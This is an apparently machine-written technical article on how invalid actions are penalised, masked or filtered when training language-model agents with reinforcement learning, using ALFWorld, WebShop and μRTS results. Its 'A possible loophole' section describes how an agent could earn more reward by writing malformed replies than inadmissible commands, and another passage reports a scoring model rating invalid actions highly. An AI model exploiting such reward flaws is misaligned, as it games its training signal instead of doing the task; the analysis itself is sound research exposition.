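# Penalties and constraints for invalid actions in training language-model agents

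## How language-model agents act and are rewarded

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks using a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants. The model reads a description of its situation and writes a reply, and ordinary software turns part of that reply into an action, such as a click on a web page or a move in a simulated house. The model then receives the outcome as text, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or runs out of steps. Developers train such agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts with numbers called rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

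A language model can write almost anything, but its environment accepts very little of it. An action is invalid if the reply contains no action or contains one that the environment cannot carry out at that moment. Invalid actions use up steps, and in training, designers must decide whether to penalize them or have the software prevent them.

### Heating an egg

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated household that agents operate by typing commands. Feng, Xue and colleagues trained agents in this household for *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), which includes a full transcript of one attempt to heat an egg and put it on a countertop. The agent was built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters.

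The first observation places the agent in the middle of a kitchen and lists more than thirty places it could go, including cabinets, drawers, two countertops, a fridge and a microwave. Along with this observation, the prompt contains the task, the recent history, the currently allowed actions, and an instruction to reason step by step inside one pair of tags and then put a single action inside another. The model writes that eggs are commonly stored in the fridge, then puts `go to fridge 1` between the action tags. A parser, a short piece of code that searches the reply for those tags, extracts the command. The environment moves the agent and returns a message that the fridge is closed.

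The agent takes ten actions, all of them valid. It opens the fridge and finds a bowl, a pan, a plate and a potato. It tries countertop 1, which has no eggs, and then countertop 2, which has three. It picks up one egg, walks to the microwave, opens it, heats the egg, goes back to countertop 1 and puts the egg down.

An agent early in its training would rarely complete the task without an error. Suppose that at the open fridge the model had written `take egg 1 from fridge 1`. This is an inadmissible action: the command parses, but the environment can't carry it out in its present state because the fridge holds no egg. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens", which it also returns for a command that works but changes nothing, so the reply gives little indication of what went wrong. Shridhar and colleagues found that their own agent, which predates today's chat models, tended to get stuck repeating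 a failed command. With a routine that tried up to five alternative commands after a failure, it solved 40% of test tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 19% without the routine.

Suppose that at countertop 2 the model writes three sensible sentences about picking up an egg but includes no action tags. This output is malformed because the parser cannot extract an action from it, so the training code needs a rule for what to do next. In *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) had the parser pick a legal action at random whenever it found none in the text, so that the attempt could continue.

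The text version of ALFWorld detects success by checking a set of facts about the room, for example that a mug is in the microwave and that the microwave is closed. Each action that takes effect changes some of these facts, so opening the microwave replaces "closed" with "open". The egg task is complete once a heated egg is on a countertop. The sample game on Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues' project website, *Aligning Text and Embodied Environments for Interactive Learning*, ends with the reply "You won!" The training code then gives a success reward. Feng and colleagues set this reward at 10, with 0 for failure, and subtracted 0.1 for each invalid action. An agent that makes both of the mistakes above but still completes the task therefore receives 10 − 0.2 = 9.8.

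### States, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning, the *state* $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, including where the agent stands, what it is holding, and what each drawer contains. The agent never sees the whole state, since a closed drawer hides its contents, but many papers use $s_t$ loosely for whatever the model reads. The *action* $a_t$ is what the agent does at step $t$.

The definition of "action" varies for language models. In the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat each token, the word or word fragment that a model generates at each step, as an action. Feng and colleagues treat the whole reply, including the reasoning, as one action. The environment receives only the command that the parser passes to it, so admissibility applies to that command.

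The *admissible set* $\mathcal{A}(s)$ contains every action that the environment will carry out in state $s$. It changes from step to step. For example, `take egg 1 from countertop 2` is admissible while the agent is at countertop 2 and the egg is there, but not after the agent picks up the egg.

A *policy* $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is the language model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

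An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from the first observation to success or to a step limit, which Feng and colleagues set at 50 for ALFWorld. The *return* from step $t$ adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $T$ is the last step. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With the value of 0.95 that Feng and colleagues used, the final action of the ten-step egg episode has a return of 10, and the first has a return of $10 \times 0.95^9$, or about 6.3. When each token counts as an action, Yang and colleagues note, the usual choice is $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting.

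### From rewards to updates

The reward cannot tell the model what it should have written. All it supplies is a number for what the model did write. Policy gradient methods make use of that number in a simple way: they raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower the probability of actions that turned out worse. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimate of the direction in which to move the parameters:

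$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

The gradient term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than a baseline. The update follows the gradient direction if the advantage is positive and goes the opposite way if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction makes the update stronger. The hat marks an estimate, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the steps the agent took. The formula treats invalid actions like any others, so an invalid action becomes less likely only if its advantage is negative, which depends on the rewards and the baseline.

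Two algorithms built on this idea, PPO and GRPO, dominate the training of language models today, according to Yang and colleagues. PPO, short for Proximal Policy Optimization, comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It deals with the danger that one batch of experience moves the policy too far. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

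$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

where the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$. Once a good action has become 20% more likely than it was, making it likelier still gains nothing. Once a bad action has become 20% less likely, pushing it down further gains nothing either. For the baseline, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, PPO in practice relies on a learned value function, a second model that predicts the return from each state.

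That second model takes memory and needs training of its own. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does without it. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. For attempt $i$ out of $N$, with total reward $R_i$,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

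where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that eight agents try the egg task from the same starting point, that two succeed and earn 10, that six fail and earn 0, and that nobody produces an invalid action. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 4.33. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every step of an episode shares that one number, so the detour to the egg-free fridge in a winning attempt gets as much credit as the heating of the egg.

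Feng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with both algorithms. It solved 14.8% of ALFWorld tasks before training, 80.4% after PPO, and 77.6% after GRPO. Their own method, which also compares different actions taken from the same state, reached 90.8%. These gains are evidence that reinforcement learning works on this kind of task. But all of these runs applied the same 0.1 penalty for an invalid action, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

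### ALFWorld and WebShop

Much of the evidence on invalid actions comes from two environments, one of which is ALFWorld. It has six types of household task: placing an object somewhere, cleaning an object and placing it, heating an object and placing it, cooling an object and placing it, placing two objects, and examining an object under a lamp. Shridhar and colleagues provide 3,553 training tasks and 120 rooms, some of which they hold back for testing.

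*ALFWorld* comes in parallel text and image versions. In the image version, a 3D simulator renders the room, the agent receives pictures, and a controller breaks each command, such as `go to fridge 1`, into small physical movements. The same command can be admissible in one version and inadmissible in the other. For example, the text version lets an agent put a large pot into a small microwave, but the 3D simulator may not allow it. According to the *ALFWorld* code page (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), only the text version supplies the list of admissible commands at every step, so a method that depends on this list has to get it from somewhere else in the image version.

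*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products from Amazon and 12,087 written shopping requests. The agent searches, opens products, picks options such as size and colour, and buys something. On the search page it can only search, and on every other page it can only click that page's buttons, so typing a new search on a product page is inadmissible.

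WebShop's own reward gives partial credit. It counts how many of the requested attributes and options the purchased product matches, adds one if the price is within the limit, and divides by the total number of requirements, including price. It then multiplies the result by a factor that is low when the product is of the wrong type. For example, a request for black-and-blue sneakers, waterproof, with soft soles, for under $90 has two attributes (waterproof and soft soles), one option (the color) and a price limit. A waterproof black-and-blue pair with hard soles at $80 meets three of the four requirements and scores 0.75. Yao and colleagues report the average reward times 100 as the task score, and the share of episodes with a perfect 1 as the success rate. Their best agent had a task score of 62.4 but a success rate of 28.7%. Feng and colleagues dropped the partial credit and trained with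 a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, as in ALFWorld.

### Why free text makes the problem larger

Invalid moves are an old problem in reinforcement learning, but the problem is milder for conventional game-playing agents. In blackjack, for example, the player can stand or hit, so a network built for the game has one output for each move and cannot produce anything else. Even when some moves are illegal in certain positions, the designer knows the full list of moves beforehand.

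A language model has no such list. With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, it can write $|V|^n$ different strings of $n$ tokens. Shridhar and colleagues first tried to train their agent by reinforcement learning alone. The agent composed commands token by token, was rewarded only for completing the goal, and made no meaningful progress. They put the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at $7.02 \times 10^{-44}$. This figure may be a mistake, because BERT, the language model they built on, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which gives $7.02 \times 10^{44}$ strings of length ten and a chance of about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$ for any one of them. Either chance is negligible. They gave up on reinforcement learning for these tasks and trained the agent to imitate a rule-based expert.

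Training on ALFWorld now works at all because modern language models already have a sense of what people plausibly do in kitchens, but that is only part of what an agent needs. Wu, Min and colleagues point out in *Tackling AlfWorld with Action Attention and Common Sense from Language Models* that text generated directly from a language model may make a reasonable story that a low-level agent cannot execute. For example, it is reasonable to look for an egg in the fridge, but the agent cannot take the egg from there if it is on the countertop.

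Knowing the grammar of the commands doesn't tell an agent which commands are admissible. The ALFWorld prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives the model ten templates to fill in, such as "take [object] from [object]". Shridhar and colleagues found that filling such templates with every available object could produce thousands of commands at a single step. Zhai and colleagues print a prompt that lists 49 admissible commands for an agent standing at an open cabinet.

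Developers have three main ways to handle invalid actions. They can mask them, setting their probability to zero before the model picks an action. They can list the valid actions in the prompt, though the model can still write something else. Or they can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each invalid action, so that training makes such actions rarer but not impossible.

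## Deciding what counts as an invalid action

Masking, listing and penalising all require a test that separates valid actions from invalid ones. Researchers define this test in different ways, and their definition determines which mistakes are penalised. For example, one published rule gives a penalty of 0.1 for a reply in the wrong format, while another gives none.

### Where an action can go wrong

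*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates malformed outputs from inadmissible actions, and one of its ALFWorld transcripts shows how easily an inadmissible action arises. The agent walks to cabinet 1, sees that it is closed, and types `go to cabinet 1` again. The command is well formed and worked one step earlier, but the agent is already there, so the environment returns "Nothing happens."

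Some admissible actions also change nothing. Zhai and colleagues print an ALFWorld prompt that lists `look`, `inventory` and `examine cabinet 1` alongside commands that move objects. These three give the agent information but leave the room unchanged. A rule that treated every action that leaves the room unchanged as invalid would penalize the agent for gathering information.

Looking around may well be useful. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran two trained agents on the same 128 ALFWorld episodes. The agent that used `examine` an average of 0.37 times per episode solved 95.3% of the tasks, while the one that used it 0.07 times solved 89.1%. The agents' training also differed in other ways, so examining things may not have caused the higher score.

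Other actions that change nothing only waste a step. In a number game that Zhai and colleagues built, the agent changes a number between 0 and 5 by choosing "+" or "-". Both symbols are always legal, but "+" has no effect when the number is already 5. Moves into walls are harder to classify in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The prompt that Feng, Han and colleagues use lists up, down, left and right as admissible at every step, although the agent can't walk through walls. A designer could call a move into a wall admissible, because the prompt lists it, or invalid, because it does nothing.

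### Detecting each kind of failure

Malformed outputs are the easiest invalid actions to detect, because the parser either finds an action in the reply or doesn't. This check requires no information about the agent's environment, such as the room or web page it is in.

A program needs information from the environment to detect an inadmissible action, and the text version of ALFWorld provides two sources. The first is a list of admissible commands, which the program can check before sending a command. According to Dupty and colleagues, this list contains exactly the actions whose preconditions are met. A precondition is a fact that must be true for the action to work, such as the egg being in the fridge. The second source is the environment's response, which is "Nothing happens" whenever a command's preconditions aren't met. But that message can also follow a command that worked, so a program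 that relies on it alone can mistake an admissible action for an inadmissible one.

WebShop has no such message to search for. Feng, Han and colleagues note that an invalid action there can leave the agent on the same page with the same options selected. A program could compare the page before and after each action, but it couldn't tell an invalid action from a harmless click that changes nothing. It is safer to check each click against the page's list of available actions beforehand.

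Feng, Han and colleagues also had problems when they checked only the format of actions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using rewards from a separate model that scored each action. Their code checked that the output had the right syntax but not that the command was on the admissible list. They stopped the run after about 57 training steps and examined 100 actions from four attempts by a copy of the agent saved at step 50. All 100 actions were inadmissible, often because the agent had packed several commands into one, and none of the four attempts succeeded. Yet the scoring model gave these actions an average raw score of 97.8. When the agent that originally came with the scoring model acted in the same 100 situations, all of its actions were admissible, but their average score was 0.19.

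### One name for several rules

The phrase "invalid action" can refer to any of these tests. In *VH-GPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train an agent with occasional help from a teacher model. They give a reward of 10 for success and subtract 0.1 for each "invalidly formatted action". Taken literally, that covers only malformed outputs, though they don't say how their code judges the format. In ALFWorld, Zhai and colleagues instead subtract 1 for any action outside the admissible set. Dupty and colleagues call an action invalid if its preconditions aren't met.

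In the previous section, an agent trying to heat an egg made two mistakes. It tried to take an egg from a fridge that had none, and it wrote a reply with no action in it. The table shows how each definition classifies these mistakes.

| Work | What is invalid | Taking an egg that isn't there | Reply with no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A badly formatted action | Costs nothing | Costs 0.1 |
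| Zhai and colleagues | An action outside the admissible set | Costs 1 | Costs nothing; the parser picks a legal action at random |
| Dupty and colleagues | An action with a failed precondition | Invalid | Outside the definition |
| Feng, Han and colleagues | A reply that fails to parse or an inadmissible action | Invalid | Invalid |

If each mistake carried a penalty of 0.1, the agent would finish with 9.8. Under Li and colleagues' wording, it finishes with 9.9 because the command about the missing egg is well formatted.

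Measured rates of invalid actions also depend on the definition. Feng, Han and colleagues report that before training, 41.0% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's actions in ALFWorld were invalid, as were 33.1% of the states it reached, meaning that the environment returned only "Nothing happens." After 50 training steps, the rate for states was slightly higher than the rate for actions, at 0.3% against 0%. Comparing invalid-action rates from two papers therefore means little unless both used the same test for invalidity.

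### What happens next

Once the software has detected an invalid action, the designer has to decide what happens next. The mildest option is to leave the environment as it was, so that the agent only loses a step. How much the agent learns from this depends on whether the training method discounts later rewards. With the discount factor of 0.95 from the previous section, the first action of the ten-step egg episode has a return of 6.3. If the agent wastes a step first, the return from that wasted step is $10 \times 0.95^{10}$, or about 6.0. The delay alone therefore lowers the return by about 0.3, three times as much as a 0.1 penalty would. But GRPO in its basic form compares only the total reward of each attempt, so a wasted step makes no difference unless the agent runs out of steps.

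An error message can help the agent within the same attempt if it explains the error, which "Nothing happens." does not. Dupty and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent with PPO for 100 steps and tested it in familiar rooms. After a failed command, its next command was admissible only 47.2% of the time. Of all its failures, 62.5% were exact repeats of a command that had already failed in the same episode. In one game, the agent picked up a mug it was supposed to cool, then kept trying to go to where it already was until it ran out of steps. Another agent, which they trained with the method of Feng, Xue and colleagues, did better, recovering after 88.9% of its failures. Dupty and colleagues' own remedy was to add a penalty for repeated observations, which is covered later in the discussion of what penalties miss.

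Ending the episode at the first invalid action, as some chess training does, is much harsher. The agent loses any chance of success, which gives it a strong reason to avoid mistakes, but it never practises recovering from one. It may also see very little of the task. If 41% of an untrained agent's actions are invalid, and errors are independent, its chance of getting through ten actions without an error is $0.59^{10}$, or about 0.5%.

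A designer might instead drop invalid steps from the training data. A dropped step contributes nothing to the policy gradient, so training would neither encourage nor discourage the invalid action directly. *RewardFlow* includes a filter that resembles this but does something narrower.

Feng, Han and colleagues combine several attempts at the same task into a graph, in which each point is a distinct situation and each arrow is an action leading from one situation to the next. A situation has a value of $0.9^d$, where $d$ is the number of arrows on the shortest route from it to success. Each action is scored by the change in value it causes.

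Failed commands can corrupt this map. Suppose two agents are each carrying a cooled apple that belongs in the microwave. Agent A is at the fridge, three steps from success: it must walk to the microwave, open it and put the apple in. Agent B is already at the open microwave. Both type an impossible command and read "Nothing happens." If the map treats that message as a single situation, both agents appear to be in the same place. Agent B then puts the apple in the microwave, so the message appears to be one step from success, with a value of 0.9. The fridge then appears to be two steps from success, with a value of 0.81. Agent A's failed command therefore earns $0.9 - 0.81 = 0.09$, while walking to the microwave, which would bring it closer to success, earns $0.81 - 0.81 = 0$.

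The filter leaves failed commands off the map. Agent A's position then has its correct value of $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and walking to the microwave earns about 0.08. The problem is smaller in WebShop and Sokoban, because an invalid action can appear on the map as an arrow from a situation back to itself, which makes the change in value zero.

With a 3-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, Feng, Han and colleagues report a success rate of 75.5% with the filter and 60.2% without it. But the filter applies only to the map. Every reply, including the invalid ones, stays in the data that updates the policy, and invalid actions also receive a penalty of 0.1 (0.01 in tasks that use a search engine). The 15-point gap therefore measures how much failed commands damage the map, not whether an agent should learn from its invalid actions. A second experiment is consistent with this. Feng, Han and colleagues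 added the same filter, along with their rules for recognising identical situations, to the method of Feng, Xue and colleagues, which doesn't use a map. Success rose only from 75.2% to 78.6%, in a longer training run and with one run per method.

### RL4VLM from prompt to result

The method of Zhai and colleagues, RL4VLM, substitutes a random legal action when a reply contains none. The agent is a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters, which means that it reads images as well as text. At each step it sees a picture and a prompt with the task, the legal actions and the required format. It writes its reasoning under the heading "thoughts" and then a command under the heading "action". The parser $f$ turns the reply $v$ into an action:

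$$f(v) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } v \text{ contains "action": "}a\text{"} \\ \text{a random draw from the legal actions} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In ALFWorld the environment then returns a reward:

$$r_t = 50\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{task complete}\} + \mathbf{1}\{\text{subgoal reached}\} - \mathbf{1}\{a_t \notin \mathcal{A}(s_t)\}$$

Each $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. An agent that reaches two subgoals, types three inadmissible commands and then completes the task receives $50 + 2 - 3 = 49$.

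PPO also needs the probability of the chosen action, and the reasoning complicates this calculation. In ALFWorld, the reasoning's log-probability averaged −20.3, compared with −0.4 for the command. Adding the two would let the reasoning dominate the sum, even though the parser ignores it. Zhai and colleagues therefore multiply the reasoning term by a factor $\lambda$, set at 0.2 for ALFWorld, which brings its average to about −4.1. In the number game, training worked with $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 0.5 but failed at 0.1 or below and at 0.7 or above.

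#### A possible loophole

The penalty in this reward depends on $a_t$, which is the parser's output and not necessarily the model's choice. If the model writes no action, the parser supplies a legal one, so the penalty doesn't apply, and the published equations contain no other penalty for the missing action.

A malformed reply can also receive undeserved reward, because the training algorithm stores it with the reward for the random action that the environment carried out instead. If that action happens to reach a subgoal, PPO may make similar malformed replies more likely. The formula for the action's probability doesn't fit this case, since it requires a command and the reply has none.

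If one of the 49 admissible commands in the printed prompt reaches a subgoal, a malformed output earns 1/49, or about 0.02, on average at that step, while an inadmissible command earns −1. An agent that can't tell which commands are admissible would therefore do better, at least for that step, by producing malformed output.

The loophole is less attractive because the prompt lists the admissible commands, so the agent can avoid the penalty by copying one, and a well-chosen command earns the whole point for a subgoal. Zhai and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on example replies in the correct format before reinforcement learning, which should have made malformed outputs rare. The success rates and returns they report don't show how often the parser chose at random. A designer could remove the loophole by penalizing a failed parse before drawing the random action.

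#### What the results show about the penalty

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld and on four simpler tasks, which they group as card tasks: NumberLine (the number game described above), EZPoints, Points24 and Blackjack. In EZPoints, the agent builds a formula from the numbers on two cards, aiming for 12, while Points24 uses four cards and a target of 24. In both games, the agent loses 1 point for each illegal action, such as using a card twice, and the formula doesn't change. The table gives success rates after the initial fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

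| Task | Before RL | After RL | Charge for an illegal or inadmissible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumberLine | 24.8% | 89.4% | None: both moves are always legal |
| Blackjack | 23.1% | 40.2% | None: both moves are always legal |
| EZPoints | 23.0% | 50.0% | 1 |
| Points24 | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1 |
| Average of the four card tasks | 18.4% | 45.5% | |
| ALFWorld | 17.7% | 21.7% | 1 |

These results don't isolate the effect of the penalty for invalid actions, because Zhai and colleagues never removed or changed it. They varied $\lambda$, and they also ran the method without the written reasoning, which lowered the card average to 24.3% and ALFWorld to 16.3%. The card average is especially uninformative about the penalty because NumberLine and Blackjack, which account for three quarters of the 27-point gain, have no illegal moves. NumberLine does have a penalty of 1, but it applies to legal moves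 that bring the number no closer to the target.

The gain in ALFWorld is small. Success rose on four of the six task types but fell from 14.4% to 10.4% on cleaning tasks and from 28.6% to 18.0% on tasks with two objects. The figures after training are also taken from the best point on each learning curve, which makes the method look better than it is.

In the two formula games, EZPoints and Points24, a correct formula earns a reward of 10, and each illegal action or wrong final formula brings a penalty of 1. The success rate and the average return together therefore give the number of penalties per episode. In EZPoints, this number fell from about 2.8 before reinforcement learning to about 0.5 after it. In Points24, it fell only from about 13.8 to 12.1, in episodes of at most 20 steps. These numbers are approximate because the best return and the best success rate may come from different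 moments in training.

Points24 may have gone badly because the agent often misread the cards. A penalty for illegal actions is little help to an agent that can't tell which actions are legal. In one example, the model read 2, 8, 5 and a jack (worth 10) as 10, 10, 5 and 9. The formula so far was "10+", and the model added another 10, although the only card worth 10 was already in use.

Zhai and colleagues also trained a conventional network that picks from a fixed list of actions and so can't produce a malformed output. It learned to avoid illegal actions but never solved either formula game. Its average returns were −1.02 in EZPoints and −1.12 in Points24, so it made at most about one illegal action per episode. An agent can get a return of −1 by immediately choosing "=", which is legal but ends the episode with a wrong answer.

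## Letting the agent choose only among admissible actions

An agent has to make a mistake before a penalty can teach it anything. Masking prevents the mistake altogether, provided that the software knows which actions are admissible. Developers of game-playing agents used it for years before anyone tried it on language models. The neural network in such an agent gives every action on a fixed list a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

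$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp(l_i)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j)}$$

To mask an action, the software replaces its logit $l_i$ with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$, before applying softmax. The action's probability drops to practically zero, and the probabilities of the remaining actions rise so that the total is still 1.

### How a mask changes the update

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with four actions, $a_0$ to $a_3$. All four logits are 1.0, so each action has a probability of 0.25. The episode ends after one action, and the reward is always 1. Suppose the agent picks $a_0$. The policy gradient for the four logits is then

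$$[0.75,\ -0.25,\ -0.25,\ -0.25]$$

The chosen action gains $1 - 0.25$, and each of the others loses its own probability, 0.25.

Now suppose that $a_2$ is invalid and the software masks it. The other three actions each have a probability of one third, and if the agent picks $a_0$ again, the gradient is

$$[0.67,\ -0.33,\ 0,\ -0.33]$$

The zero means that the update does not change the logit of $a_2$. A penalty takes effect only after the agent tries $a_2$. If the agent then receives a reward of −1, the gradient is $[0.25, 0.25, -0.75, 0.25]$. With a step size of 1, this update would cut the probability of $a_2$ from 25% to about 11%, and the agent would have to try $a_2$ again for the penalty to lower it further.

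Huang and Ontañón prove that software outside the network can change the probabilities without making the gradient incorrect. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit as it is or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are still a differentiable function of the network's parameters. The policy gradient theorem requires nothing more, so the second gradient above is the true gradient of the masked policy. In *ZeroCode*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) state that this holds provided that the mask does not depend on the parameters that training adjusts. A list of admissible actions supplied by the environment meets this condition because it depends on the state of the room and not on the model.

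Lee and colleagues use masked PPO to design error-correcting codes. Their agent fills in a matrix one entry at a time, and the mask excludes entries that would break a design rule. They can impose one of these rules, a limit on the number of entries per column, after training.

### Penalties and masks in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game played on a square grid. The agent earns 1 point when a worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it back to base. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. At each step the agent chooses the grid cell of the unit to command, the type of action, and details such as the direction. Usually only the base and one worker can take orders, so a randomly chosen cell contains one of them 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map, but only about 0.35% on a 24×24 map.

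They trained agents with PPO for 500,000 steps on maps of four sizes, with four random seeds for each setting, and compared four treatments:

- **Penalty:** each invalid action cost 1, 0.1, 0.01 or nothing.
- **Masking:** the agent could choose only valid units to command and valid targets to attack. It could still get other details wrong, because the mask didn't cover them.
- **Naive masking:** the agent chose its actions with the mask, but the updates used the unmasked probabilities.
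- **Masking removed:** the agent trained with the mask and then played without it.

The table shows the average return over the last ten episodes.

| Treatment | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0 | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Masking | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
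| Naive masking | 59.61 | 40 | 40 | 38.5 |
| Masking removed | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |

On the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 did as well as those trained with masking, but they needed 14.3% of the training steps to reach a return of 40, compared with 8.7% for masking. A penalty of 0.1 gave an average return of 30, which would be consistent with three runs reaching 40 and one earning nothing. On the three larger maps, training failed with every penalty and with no penalty.

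Masked agents found their first reward after 0.05% to 0.08% of training, or 250 to 400 steps. On the 10×10 map, agents without a mask took between 1.57% (with a penalty of 0.01) and 3.43% (with a penalty of 1). This delay doesn't fully explain why agents without a mask did poorly. On the 16×16 map, they found a reward after only about 0.4% of training, or about 2,000 steps, but still ended with a return of 1 or less, probably because they came across rewards too rarely to learn from them.

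The penalties stopped most invalid actions. On the 24×24 map, agents trained without a penalty chose an invalid unit about 198 times per episode, while those trained with a penalty of 0.1 or 0.01 never did. The penalized agents learned to avoid invalid actions but not to gather resources. A large penalty can make doing nothing the safest choice, as the section on penalty size discusses.

These were small networks, not language models. The network for the 24×24 map had two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 128 units, and it started from random weights. A language model chooses valid actions far more often from the start. In the previous section, 59% of an untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B's actions in ALFWorld were valid, whereas a random choice of unit on the 24×24 map is valid about 0.35% of the time. The failure of penalties on the large maps is therefore strong evidence that they fail for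 agents that almost never act validly by chance, but much weaker evidence that they fail for language models.

#### Mistakes in one state can suppress an action in another

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why agents struggle without a mask. Its example is a corridor that leads to a staircase. The action "descend" is invalid everywhere in the corridor, so training makes it less likely there. But the same network parameters also determine the action's probability at the staircase, where the agent needs it, so the agent has nearly stopped trying to descend by the time it arrives.

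They prove a limit on the probability of such an action when the agent first reaches the state $s^*$ where it is valid:

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of actions, and $K_T$ is the total suppression over $T$ training steps. With ten actions, the probability starts at 10% and is at most 0.5% once $K_T$ reaches 3. An entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, keeps the probability above zero but doesn't remove the suppression.

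The proof assumes that all actions start equally likely, that invalid actions are always worse than the best valid one, and that the network represents the new state similarly to those the agent has already visited. Household tasks also have actions like "descend". For example, an agent can heat an egg only at the microwave. But a language model doesn't start with equal probabilities, and it may already represent standing at a microwave quite differently from standing at a cabinet. Zabounidis and colleagues tested their theory in the games Craftax and MiniHack, so the strength of the effect in language models is still unknown.

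### Training with a mask and acting without one

A mask avoids this suppression, but it also zeroes the gradient for masked actions. The agent gets no feedback on them, so training does little to teach it when they are invalid.

In the "masking removed" results, Huang and Ontañón's agents earned 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest, instead of 40. On the largest map they chose an invalid unit about 150 times per episode. They still did far better than the penalised agents on the three larger maps, but on the smallest map the agents with a penalty of 0.01 beat them. An invalid command in μRTS only wastes a step, so an agent can make 150 mistakes and still gather resources. The same agent might fail completely where an error ends the episode.

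Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, see the same weakness in factory scheduling, where an agent trained with a mask still depends on it. They test two remedies side by side. For events such as machine breakdowns, they override the network's action probabilities from outside. For the factory's permanent rules, they add negative gradients for invalid actions so the network learns to avoid them.

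Zabounidis and colleagues instead train the network to predict which actions are valid. During training, the agent acts with the true mask while a separate output of the same network learns to reproduce it. The agent then uses the predicted mask when the true one is no longer available. Their agent scored 43.2 with the predicted mask and 43.9 with the true one. Mistakes about rare actions matter most, because wrongly masking "descend" at the staircase would bring back the original problem. Training the predictor requires the true mask, so this approach helps only if that mask is available during training and missing later.

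### Sampling with a mask and updating without it

Huang and Ontañón found that naive masking made the policy change far more between updates than any other treatment did, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The returns did not reveal this problem. Naive masking even earned the highest return on the smallest map, because the agent learned to cross the map and harvest more resources. Training also slowed down as the maps grew. Naive masking needed 11.7% of the training steps to reach a return of 40 on the smallest map and 49.1% on the largest, compared with 8.7% and 18.4% for proper masking.

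The four-action example helps explain the abrupt changes. The agent chooses among $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_3$, but the update uses the unmasked gradient, whose component for $a_2$ is −0.25. The update therefore lowers the logit of $a_2$ when a chosen action turns out well and raises it when one turns out badly, even though the agent never picks $a_2$. On a large map, this happens to hundreds of invalid choices at once.

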